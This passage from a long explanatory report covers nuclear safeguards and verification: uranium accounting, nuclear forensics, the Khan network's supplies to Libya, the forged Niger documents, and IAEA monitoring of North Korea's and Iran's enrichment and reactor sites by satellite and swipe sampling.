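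Uranium that Australia sells for power stations may free the buyer's own uranium for weapons, even if every entry in the accounts is correct. This matters most in countries with both power reactors and a weapons programme, such as India, which has not signed the NPT. Australia and India signed a nuclear agreement in 2014, but CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, writes that commercial exports could not begin without a separate, confidential arrangement for tracking and reporting the uranium. The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India* reports that the two governments have now finalised it.

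The accounts also depend on what other governments tell Australia. ASNO's *Output 1.3*, part of an earlier annual report, uses partners' reports, other information and ASNO's own analysis to conclude that all the material was "satisfactorily accounted for". IAEA inspections provide an independent check in Canada or Japan, but much less of one in nuclear-weapon states such as the United States, Britain and France.

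### What a sample of uranium reveals

Someone who finds an unlabelled drum has no accounting records to consult, but can send a sample to a laboratory. Nuclear forensics means measuring nuclear material to infer where it came from and how people processed it.

A mill removes most of the impurities in uranium ore but never all of them. The rare-earth elements are often the most useful impurities for tracing the uranium's origin. They are so chemically similar that milling tends to preserve their relative amounts, so the pattern in the yellowcake can still resemble that in the ore, which varies by type of deposit. Other impurities, such as sodium, can come from the mill's chemicals.

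Isotope ratios also help trace uranium's origin and history. The share of uranium-235 is almost the same in every mine, but the much smaller share of uranium-234 varies from roughly 0.0050% to 0.0059%, partly because groundwater washes it out of some rocks more easily than others. Some of the lead in uranium ore comes from the decay of the uranium, so the ratios of lead isotopes depend on the age of the deposit. Uranium-236 barely occurs in nature, so if analysts find more than a trace, the uranium has probably been in a reactor or touched equipment that handled uranium from one.

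The shape of the particles under an electron microscope can show how the mill processed the uranium. Mills use different chemicals, such as ammonia or hydrogen peroxide, to make the uranium settle out of solution, and these produce different crystals. The drying temperature also changes the size and texture of the grains.

In early 2009 Australian police raided an illegal drug laboratory and found a small jar of radioactive green powder labelled "Gamma Source". Keegan and colleagues (2014), in *Nuclear forensic analysis of an unknown uranium ore concentrate sample seized in a criminal investigation in Australia*, identified the powder as uranium concentrate. They compared its uranium, lead and strontium isotopes and its rare-earth pattern with material from a suspected source and with a database of concentrates from around the world. Because they had samples from Mary Kathleen, a closed mine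 in Queensland, they could conclude that the powder most likely came from there.

Analysts can also estimate when someone last purified the uranium. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, with a half-life of about 245,500 years. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. For material less than a few centuries old, the calculation is simple:

**age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) × 354,000**

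After 20 years there are about 5.6 thorium-230 atoms for every 100,000 uranium-234 atoms. A sample with 9 per 100,000 would be about 32 years old. One gram of natural uranium contains only about three billionths of a gram of thorium-230 after 20 years. Laboratories can measure this amount, but they must keep out stray thorium from dust and chemicals.

The method assumes that purification removed all the thorium. If it left one atom per 100,000, the sample would look three and a half years too old. Analysts can check by also dating the sample with protactinium-231, a decay product of uranium-235. If the two methods give the same age, incomplete purification is less likely. Blending an old batch with a new one also produces a misleading age, between those of the two batches.

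Uranium hexafluoride is harder to trace than yellowcake. Conversion removes most of the impurities that point to a mine, so analysts rely heavily on the uranium isotopes. Thorium dating may also show only when the gas was last moved to a new cylinder, because the thorium stays behind as a solid. Investigators faced these difficulties in Libya.

### Libya's purchases from the Khan network

Libya, an NPT member since 1975, announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. The programme's main supplier was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s. Khan took European centrifuge designs home, used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

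According to the IAEA's 2004 reports, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, along with most of the parts for another 200. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model, which could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs a year. Khan's network also supplied drawings for a nuclear weapon, but Libya never got close to using them. The advanced centrifuges arrived as large numbers of casings and other parts, with almost no rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich the uranium and are the hardest component to make.

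The network spread the work over several countries so that no single order looked like part of a centrifuge plant. A Malaysian company made precision parts, workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a trading company in Dubai handled shipments. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The agencies knew which ship to stop because they had spent years watching the network and had informants inside it.

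The network also supplied uranium hexafluoride to feed into the centrifuges. Two small cylinders reached Libya in September 2000, and a large one with about 1.7 tonnes followed in February 2001. The 1.7 tonnes included about 1.15 tonnes of natural uranium, little more than a tenth of a significant quantity. Libya could have tested centrifuges with it, but it contained only about 8 kg of uranium-235.

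### Did the gas come from North Korea?

American aircraft took the cylinders to the United States in January 2004, and government scientists tried to work out who had made the contents. Sanger and Broad (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea* that officials had attributed the uranium to North Korea with at least 90% confidence. If the officials were right, North Korea could make uranium hexafluoride and was willing to export it.

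The scientists had no sample of North Korean uranium hexafluoride, so they compared the isotopes in the Libyan material with those in uranium from other countries. They found no match and concluded, largely by elimination, that the material came from North Korea. This method works only if the reference collection includes every other plausible source. Pakistan was an obvious gap, because it is outside the NPT and does not give foreign laboratories samples of uranium from its weapons programme. Uranium-234 is also a weak identifier on its own, since uranium from mines in different countries can contain the same share of it.

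Press accounts also reported that plutonium traces on a container resembled plutonium from North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. This positive match was in one way stronger evidence than ruling out other sources. But contamination on the outside shows where the container has been, and someone could have filled it elsewhere.

Several outside experts doubted that the tests could support such confidence, and IAEA officials at the time considered the evidence inconclusive. Accounts also differed on who had sold the uranium to whom. Linzer (2005) reported in the Washington Post's *U.S. Misled Allies About Nuclear Export* that North Korea had supplied the uranium to Pakistan, which then passed it to Libya. Linzer's sources said the United States had left out Pakistan's part when it briefed Asian governments. The White House denied that it had misled anyone.

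Isotope measurements could not have settled that second dispute. A laboratory may be able to show who made the gas, but investigators need witnesses, payment records and shipping records to learn who bought and resold it. The IAEA later came to favour the North Korean attribution, judging in a 2011 report on North Korea that the country was very likely the source of the uranium in the large cylinder. North Korea is therefore the best available explanation, though the 90% figure given in 2005 was probably higher than the published evidence supported.

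### Ten missing drums

Libya still had a large stock of yellowcake after it gave up its weapons programme. It had imported more than 2,000 tonnes around 1980, much of it from Niger. On 14 March 2023, IAEA inspectors visited a store in southern Libya that the internationally recognised government did not control. They found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing. The agency had planned to inspect the site in 2022 but postponed the visit because of the security situation.

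Forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled the area, announced almost immediately that they had found the drums about 5 km away. Their spokesman suggested that fighters from Chad had taken them, perhaps hoping for weapons, and then abandoned them. A video from the scene appeared to show 18 drums, not ten. Inspectors returned later in March and found most of the uranium back at the store, but told member states that a relatively small amount was still missing.

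The missing 2.5 tonnes amounted to a quarter of a significant quantity, and anyone wanting a bomb would have had to convert and enrich it first. Inspectors knew from the accounts exactly what should have been in the store, but they discovered the loss only when they could get there. Forensic analysis could have helped them only after somebody had found the drums.

### The forged Niger documents

The accounts of Australian uranium and the records of the Libyan store rely on documents, which people can forge. In early 2003 the American government claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Part of its evidence was a set of papers that an Italian journalist had received from an informant and passed to the US embassy in Rome. They appeared to be official correspondence about a sale of 500 tonnes of uranium a year from Niger to Iraq. The story was plausible because Iraq had bought uranium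 from Niger around 1980.

The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February 2003. The agency's Iraq team compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, looked up names and dates on the internet, and found serious mistakes within hours. One letter from 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left the post in 1989. Another referred to the wrong constitution. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". The American-led invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

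The claimed sale was also implausible because five hundred tonnes was about a sixth of what Niger produced in a year. A French company ran the mines, and foreign partners had contracts for the output, so several firms would have noticed the missing uranium. An official British review in 2004 still defended the broader claim that Iraq had *sought* uranium in Africa, on the basis of other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. Even if that is right, the visit is not evidence of a sale.

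The forger carelessly used the wrong minister's name. If the name had been right, the IAEA would have had to rely on records that the forger could not alter, such as the mines' production figures and the buyers' receipts. Investigators who use customs records to look for smuggled AI chips face the same problem, because those records can also be forged.

### The uranium from Arlit

Niger and the French company Orano disagree about who owns uranium mined at Arlit, in northern Niger, but its origin is not in dispute. Orano owned 63.4% of SOMAÏR, which had mined there since 1971, until Niger's military government nationalised it in June 2025. In September an international arbitration tribunal ordered the government not to sell the uranium that Orano claims. In late November a convoy nevertheless carried uranium concentrate, about 1,000 tonnes according to press reports, from Arlit to the airport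 at Niamey, the capital.

*Uranium du Niger : Niamey a gagné la bataille politique* (Hessoun, 2026) reported in May that Niger had exported no uranium since the nationalisation. More than 1,800 tonnes of concentrate, worth about $380 million, was stuck in the country. That is well over a hundred significant quantities of natural uranium. *Uranium du Niger : la Roumanie se positionne pour un tiers du stock* (Noude, 2026) reported that the airport stock was still there in August and described leaked documents in which a Romanian company appeared to seek a third of it.

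Niger's government has since tightened its hold on the mine. World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026) reported in August that a new state company had received a permit that Orano used to hold. Camer.be's *Niger* (2026) reported that in September the prime minister told the United Nations that French control was over and that Niger would now sell its own uranium, openly and in line with its non-proliferation obligations. Amoussou's *Uranium : le Niger accélère les échanges avec la Russie* (2026) reported that the mines minister received representatives of Uranium One, a subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company, on 1 October.

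So far, Orano's lawsuit seems to have done more than any tracking system to keep the uranium in place, since a buyer would risk a legal claim. If some of it disappeared, a laboratory could probably identify it while it was still yellowcake, because French companies worked at Arlit for decades and should have reference samples. Identifying it would be much harder once a conversion plant had mixed it with other uranium.

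### What states report as lost or stolen

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. Its 145 member states contribute voluntarily. By the end of 2025 they had reported 4,626 incidents since 1993, according to Nuclear Engineering International:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents |
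|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 |
| Unclear | 1,120 |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 |

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only about 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry. When police seized material potentially usable in a weapon, they usually found grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994.

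States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents, so it doesn't mean that trafficking increased. Of the 147 incidents in 2024, the IAEA (2025) classed three as likely trafficking or malicious use and 21 as unclear.

Material is most vulnerable to theft during transport. Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database, almost 55%, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. In more than 59% of those cases, the owners never recovered the material. Over the past decade, the share of thefts in transit has risen to nearly 70%.

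Forensic laboratories examine some of the seized material. At an IAEA meeting in September 2025, Australian and Philippine officials described their joint work on trafficked depleted uranium in the Philippines, according to *Philippines Partners with Australia and IAEA to Strengthen Nuclear Forensics Capabilities*.

The database records what states noticed and chose to report. The IAEA does not know how many illegal sales succeeded, which it says makes the illicit market difficult to describe accurately. A government that secretly buys uranium for a weapons programme, as Libya did, has no reason to report the purchase.

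## Watching North Korea by satellite after the inspectors left

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009 and has not let them back. The agency now follows the country's nuclear programme through satellite images and whatever the government publishes. It focuses mostly on Yongbyon, a complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang that makes plutonium and enriches uranium. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices since 2006.

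Satellite photographs were already useful at Yongbyon when inspectors could still go there. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 g of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes and measured americium-241, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

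Waste from the process might have settled the question. Early American satellite photographs showed a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant, with what looked like pipe trenches between them. In later photographs, earth covered the lower storey. Inspectors had not yet received this information when they visited in September 1992, and they saw a one-storey building with no sign of a basement. North Korea then refused to let them return and take samples, which led to the dispute over special inspections in 1993.

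### Signs of a running reactor

Most of North Korea's plutonium comes from a small reactor that started up in 1986. It is usually called the 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output, but it produces about 20 megawatts of heat. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (2014) describes a core of 50 tonnes of natural uranium in about 8,000 rods, surrounded by graphite. Carbon dioxide carries the heat out of the core, and river water cools the gas.

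The operators can hide the reactor core under a roof, but they still have to release its heat. Until 2008 much of it left through a cooling tower, and analysts could look for the plume of steam. North Korea demolished the tower that year under a disarmament deal and later restarted the reactor without it, so the heat now goes into the river. Removing 20 MW of heat takes about 480 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C.

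Water flowing from an outlet shows only that the pumps are running, perhaps for a test. Analysts need a sign that the water is warm, such as a plume in a thermal image or melted ice in winter. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) applies this reasoning to a newer and larger light water reactor next door, designed to produce 100 MW of heat. The agency saw a strong flow of water from mid-October 2023. In December, during a cold spell, it saw steam and melting ice in the river, and concluded that the reactor had started a self-sustaining chain reaction.

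Interruptions in the flow can also show whether the operators had time to replace the reactor's fuel. In the year to August 2024, the IAEA counted eleven stops of a few days each at the small reactor and one of up to 26 days. A few days is too short to replace the fuel. In 1994, the operators needed roughly a month just to unload it, even working round the clock with a new machine.

After the spent fuel has cooled in a pond, lorries take it in special containers to the reprocessing plant, which North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. Analysts watch the boiler house that supplies the plant with steam, because how long the boilers run helps them tell reprocessing from other work. In 2021 the boilers ran for about five months, which the IAEA considered consistent with reprocessing a full core. In 2023 they ran for about two months, and the IAEA attributed this to waste treatment or maintenance.

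Thermal images can add to this evidence. Analysts at 38 North, an American website on North Korea, used them in *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) to infer at least two unreported reprocessing campaigns between September 2016 and June 2017. They couldn't tell how much plutonium the campaigns had produced.

Each sign has an innocent explanation, and an image shows a lorry only if the satellite passes at the right moment. The evidence is much stronger when the signs come in the expected order: a long shutdown, then lorries, then months of steam. Vehicles and deliveries also help analysts work out what new buildings are for. In 2024 the IAEA saw tanks and vessels arriving at new buildings in the fuel fabrication plant, two of which looked suited to chemical processing. It cautioned that, without access, it could not confirm what was happening at any of the facilities.

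### From heat to plutonium

If analysts know how much heat a reactor has produced, they can estimate how much plutonium it has made. Each fission releases about the same amount of energy and also frees neutrons, a fairly steady share of which turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* notes that, in reactors of this design, the plutonium produced is directly proportional to the megawatt-days of operation. One megawatt-day, a megawatt of heat sustained for a day, yields about 0.9 g:

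**20 MW × 300 days × 0.9 g = 5,400 g, or 5.4 kg a year**

This is about two-thirds of a significant quantity. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) gives a similar figure of up to 6 kg a year, enough for about one weapon.

Any percentage error in the power or the number of days produces the same percentage error in the plutonium:

| Heat output | Days of operation | Plutonium a year |
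|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 300 | 5.4 kg |
| 15 MW | 300 | 4.1 kg |
| 25 MW | 300 | 6.8 kg |
| 20 MW | 240 | 4.3 kg |
| 15 MW | 240 | 3.2 kg |
| 25 MW | 330 | 7.4 kg |

Suppose the analyst's figure for power is uncertain by 20%, the number of days by 10% and the yield per megawatt-day by 5%. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(20² + 10² + 5²), or about 23%, so the estimate is 5.4 ± 1.2 kg.

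Over many years, the reactor's power matters most to the plutonium estimate, because an error in it accumulates like the bias from a badly calibrated tank, while errors in counting operating days partly cancel. If the reactor runs at 16 MW rather than the assumed 20, the calculation would give 54 kg of plutonium after ten years when the true figure was about 43 kg, a difference of more than one significant quantity. Satellite images are also better at showing whether the reactor is running than at what power.

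Published estimates of North Korea's plutonium are uncertain. Albright estimated that the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 contained 25 kg of plutonium, plus or minus 8 kg, depending on how the operators had run the reactor. In 2010 the American physicist Siegfried Hecker estimated the country's stock at 24 to 42 kg. *Future Directions in the DPRK's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright 2015) gave a narrower range of 30 to 34 kg of separated plutonium for the end of 2014.

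If inspectors returned, they could sample the reactor's graphite and estimate plutonium production more accurately than satellite images allow. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in the graphite, so the samples would show roughly how many neutrons it had absorbed over its lifetime. From that, inspectors could calculate roughly how much plutonium the reactor had made.

### Reactors before start-up

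These methods work only once a reactor is running. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large, plain building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The American government said it was a nearly finished reactor, similar to the one at Yongbyon and built with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building earlier but could not tell from overhead images what it was.

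The building had no cooling tower and few obvious defences. Its builders put light walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, hiding the outline that analysts knew from Yongbyon, and buried the pipes to a pump house on the river. Photographs taken inside the building revealed that it held a reactor. The United States published them in April 2008, and they showed the reactor's steel-lined vessel and a pattern of fuel and control-rod openings like the one at Yongbyon.

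Syria cleared the ruins and quickly built something else on the site. It let the IAEA visit once, in June 2008, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria maintained that the destroyed building had been a non-nuclear military site and refused further visits there. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Even when analysts know that a building is a reactor, they can misjudge how close it is to working. In *North Korea from 30,000 feet*, Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin (2012) used satellite images of Yongbyon's light water reactor to follow its construction month by month and build a three-dimensional model. By November 2011 the outside was almost finished, but they warned that the machinery inside, the harder part, would take at least two more years. The IAEA did not see the reactor start up for almost twelve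 years.

### The centrifuge hall under a blue roof

On 12 November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a uranium enrichment plant. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes how he and two Stanford colleagues walked up to an observation deck, expecting to see at most a few small groups of centrifuges. Below them were two long halls that, according to the chief engineer, held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, which are sets of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages.

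Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel rods. The staff said they had started converting it in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. Satellite images showed the exterior work, including a bright blue roof about 120 m long, but did not reveal its purpose. Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site".

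A centrifuge plant needs very little energy. The engineer told Hecker that this one could do 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. If each unit takes 100 kWh, about twice what modern commercial plants need, the centrifuges draw an average of about 90 kW. Even if ventilation and cooling triple that, the plant gives off less than 2% as much heat as the small reactor. A centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary factory, whereas Iraq's magnets at Tarmiya needed so much electricity that inspectors noticed the supply.

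Hecker calculated that the centrifuge plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea set it up for that. At 90% enrichment this is 1.4 significant quantities, about twice as many as the reactor produces in plutonium. The staff said they were making low-enriched fuel for the light water reactor. Hecker could not confirm this, or even that the centrifuges were running, but noted that inspectors or instruments on site could easily check the enrichment level.

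The older images became more useful after the visit. According to Milonopoulos and colleagues, the building still looked the same in June 2009 as when the inspectors left. In September 2009, North Korea announced that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. The researchers concluded that the country must have had a pilot plant somewhere else, which nobody had seen in any image, because it could not have gutted the building, refitted it and completed those experiments in three months.

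### The argument over Kangson

The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (July 2018) identified a second suspected enrichment plant, on the outskirts of Pyongyang. The site had a large main hall and a perimeter wall about a kilometre long. Snow melted on the hall's roof in winter, which suggested activity inside. An American government source said this was the site intelligence agencies called Kangson. Other analysts doubted from the start that it was an enrichment plant. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location in particular pointed to some other use.

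The most detailed case against Kangson being an enrichment plant is *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (38 North, 2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA. Satellite images taken during construction suggested that the main building might have a heavy upper floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing hundreds of kilograms, which Heinonen thought too heavy for an upper floor, and engineers would be reluctant to put centrifuges beneath such a floor. The middle hall also seemed taller than centrifuges needed. Heinonen could not find air-conditioning units like those visible at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's enrichment plant, and thought Kangson more likely made centrifuge parts.

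Heinonen also expected lorries to move 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year at a plant of this size, but a United Nations panel reported that governments watching the site had seen none. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely they were watching. If each of 50 transfers were visible for two hours and a satellite took one picture a week at a random time, the chance of catching at least one transfer in a year would be about 45%. Governments probably had many more images, but The Diplomat had noted what looked like an opening large enough for lorries to drive into the hall, where satellites could not see them.

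North Korea began adding an annex to the main building at Kangson in February 2024. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) said the annex's layout of small rooms was "not suitable for a centrifuge hall" and suggested storage, workshops or offices. On 13 September, state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges, but did not name the site.

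Analysts compared the rooms in the photographs with the buildings in satellite images. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) identified Kangson, with its new annex, as the likely match. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reported that some experts still thought Kim might have visited Yongbyon or a third site. By June 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant". In August 2026, the agency reported signs that enrichment had been under way in the annex since January.

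The evidence now strongly favours the people who identified Kangson as an enrichment site in 2018. Heinonen had argued against them from what enrichment plants normally look like, but North Korea did not have to build a normal one. A newer plant at Yongbyon has centrifuges on both floors, close to the arrangement Heinonen considered improbable. He was right, though, that images of the outside could not settle the matter. North Korea largely settled it by choosing to publish photographs of the inside, which it could have timed or staged to look stronger.

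### The newest plants

After Kangson, analysts knew better what to look for. North Korea began constructing a new building at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the exterior by early June 2025, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. That month, a year before North Korea showed anyone the interior, Grossi pointed out that the building resembled Kangson. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported that outside analysts had reached the same view from commercial images.

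Kim visited a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026, and state media again published photographs without giving its location. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction, when parts of the building were still open to view. In its 28 August report, the IAEA identified the plant as the new Yongbyon building and estimated that its two floors could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

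The agency did not use that to estimate an amount of uranium. Financial News (2026) reported that the agency could not confirm the number of centrifuges, their performance or how much they were running. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, an outside analysis published by Arms Control Wonk, estimates that Kangson's main hall has 3,936 centrifuges in 24 cascades, each machine doing 4 units of separative work a year, and that together they could produce about 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. On the same assumptions, 28 cascades would produce about 85 kg. The article's estimates for the new plant range from 73 to 98 kg a year, depending on how tightly North Korea packs the machines.

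The figure of 4 units per machine matters just as much. If each machine did 5, the result would rise from 85 kg to 106 kg, but the building would look the same from above.

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, estimated that North Korea could produce a total of about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 13 significant quantities, compared with less than one of plutonium from the small reactor. An error of a quarter in VERTIC's total would be more than three significant quantities. Analysts can estimate the plutonium fairly well, but most of North Korea's new bomb material probably now comes from plants whose output they can only guess at from floor space.

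Construction has continued since the August report. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November that North Korea had begun another extension to its original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). The news service NK Pro had already spotted the work in September (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).

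The Korea Times also lists Kusong, north-west of Pyongyang, as a place where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium. Estimates of total enrichment capacity leave out any undiscovered plants. In 2020, Heinonen still listed the location of North Korea's early enrichment research plant as unknown.

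## Iran's monitored supply chain and its unverified uranium

Unlike North Korea, which has kept inspectors out for 17 years, Iran once let IAEA inspectors follow uranium from the mine to the centrifuge, count centrifuge parts as workshops made them, and read enrichment levels from instruments on the pipes. Iran ended much of that access in 2021. Since Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, the agency has not been able to check the uranium those plants made, including enough highly enriched material for about ten bombs.

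### Natanz and Fordow

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. It described one, near Natanz, as a plant for making reactor fuel. Nobody has established where the group got its information, though some accounts trace it to a foreign intelligence service. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of the Natanz site that showed two huge halls under construction below ground level. The institute concluded that Iran was probably building a centrifuge plant.

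The exiles had revealed the site's location but were wrong about its purpose. The images helped correct this error, partly because the builders had not yet covered the halls with concrete and earth. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 assembled centrifuges in a pilot plant. The underground halls had room for around 50,000.

Iran argued that it had broken no rule by building Natanz in secret. At the time, it did not have to send the IAEA a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Later in 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires states to send the design as soon as they decide to build.

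The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had known of it for years. Satellite images had shown tunnels but not their purpose, so the agencies relied on other intelligence, reportedly including human sources, to judge that the tunnels were for centrifuges.

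Inspectors reached Fordow in October 2009 and found a nearly finished plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's first centrifuge model did roughly one unit of separative work a year, so the plant could do about 3,000. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes more than 100,000 units, which would have taken Fordow over 30 years. Its size was much better suited to making weapon material. Iran said it had started work there in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

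### What inspectors learn from a cotton cloth

Enrichment plants leak small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles that settle on floors, pipes and clothing. In swipe sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with squares of cotton cloth, seal the cloths in bags and send them to specialised laboratories.

A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. That is enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure the share of uranium-235.

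A laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average enrichment of the uranium on it, or it can examine the particles one at a time. If a cloth picks up 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 54%, the average is about 1.2%, which looks like slightly enriched uranium. Only examining the particles individually reveals that highly enriched uranium, or something contaminated with it, has been in the room. Neither method shows how much there was, and particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

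Iran said in early 2003 that the workshop of Kalaye Electric, a company in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. Inspectors asked to take swipe samples there, and Iran put them off until August. By then workers had substantially renovated the building. The samples still contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium particles, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002.

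Some of the particles were enriched to around 36% and 54%, far above anything Iran was known to have made. Iran said they had come in on imported parts, which it had bought through the Khan network. The IAEA compared the particles with swipe samples from Pakistani centrifuge components and concluded in 2005 that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

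In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Satellite images showed that shipping containers had left the site and that workers had scraped the ground. Inspectors took swipe samples there in February 2019 and found chemically processed particles of natural uranium. Later analysis also found traces of enriched uranium.

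The IAEA said Iran's explanations were not technically credible. It eventually concluded that the containers had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from an undeclared programme that Iran had pursued until the early 2000s. The agency does not know where the containers went. Inspectors can use swipe samples to detect that a site once held uranium, even long after its removal, but not to trace where it went.

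### Monitoring under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits that included enriching to no more than 3.67% and stopping enrichment at Fordow, both for 15 years. Inspectors would soon notice a breach at the declared plants. The negotiators also wanted to make a secret plant hard to supply, so they extended monitoring to the steps before enrichment:

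| Step | What the deal provided | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and mills | The IAEA could follow all uranium concentrate, including imports, to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge manufacture | The IAEA could monitor production and stocks of rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between tubes | 20 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Inspectors could visit daily | 15 years |
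| Nuclear-related imports | A commission of the deal's members reviewed each purchase, and the UN Security Council approved it | 10 years |

The IAEA also installed instruments at Natanz that measured enrichment continuously. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside a pipe can measure how much of it is in the gas. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of uranium, and dividing the first amount by the second gives the enrichment. Inspectors no longer had to wait for a laboratory to analyse a sample.

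A secret plant that starts with natural uranium would need about 6 tonnes of it and 5,400 units of separative work to produce one significant quantity at 90% enrichment, if the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235. Doing that in a year would take more than 5,000 centrifuges of Iran's first model. Iran would have had to obtain the uranium without the IAEA noticing, convert it in secret, make thousands of rotors outside the monitored workshops and import special materials outside the approved channel.

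If inspectors had only a 40% chance of noticing each of these four steps, and the chances were independent, Iran would hide all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Inspectors would notice at least one step the other 87% of the time. If Iran had only two steps to hide, that figure would fall to 64%. The real chances are probably not independent, since a government that hides one step well is likely to hide the others well too. A state could also avoid some steps by using material or parts it had kept.

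Turquzabad showed that this last possibility was real. The containers were there during the first two years of the deal, and inspectors visited only after Israel had identified the site. The monitoring was designed mainly to track new uranium and new centrifuge parts, and it did much less to find what Iran had already hidden.

Critics of the deal also objected that Iran could delay inspectors' access to a suspect site for up to 24 days. Uranium particles survived a renovation at Kalaye, which suggests that 24 days would often be too short to remove every trace. But a workshop that only assembled centrifuges would have no uranium particles for inspectors to find, and Iran might be able to empty it in that time.

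### How the IAEA lost track

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept within the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in mid-2019, and was enriching uranium to 20% by January 2021 and to 60% by April.

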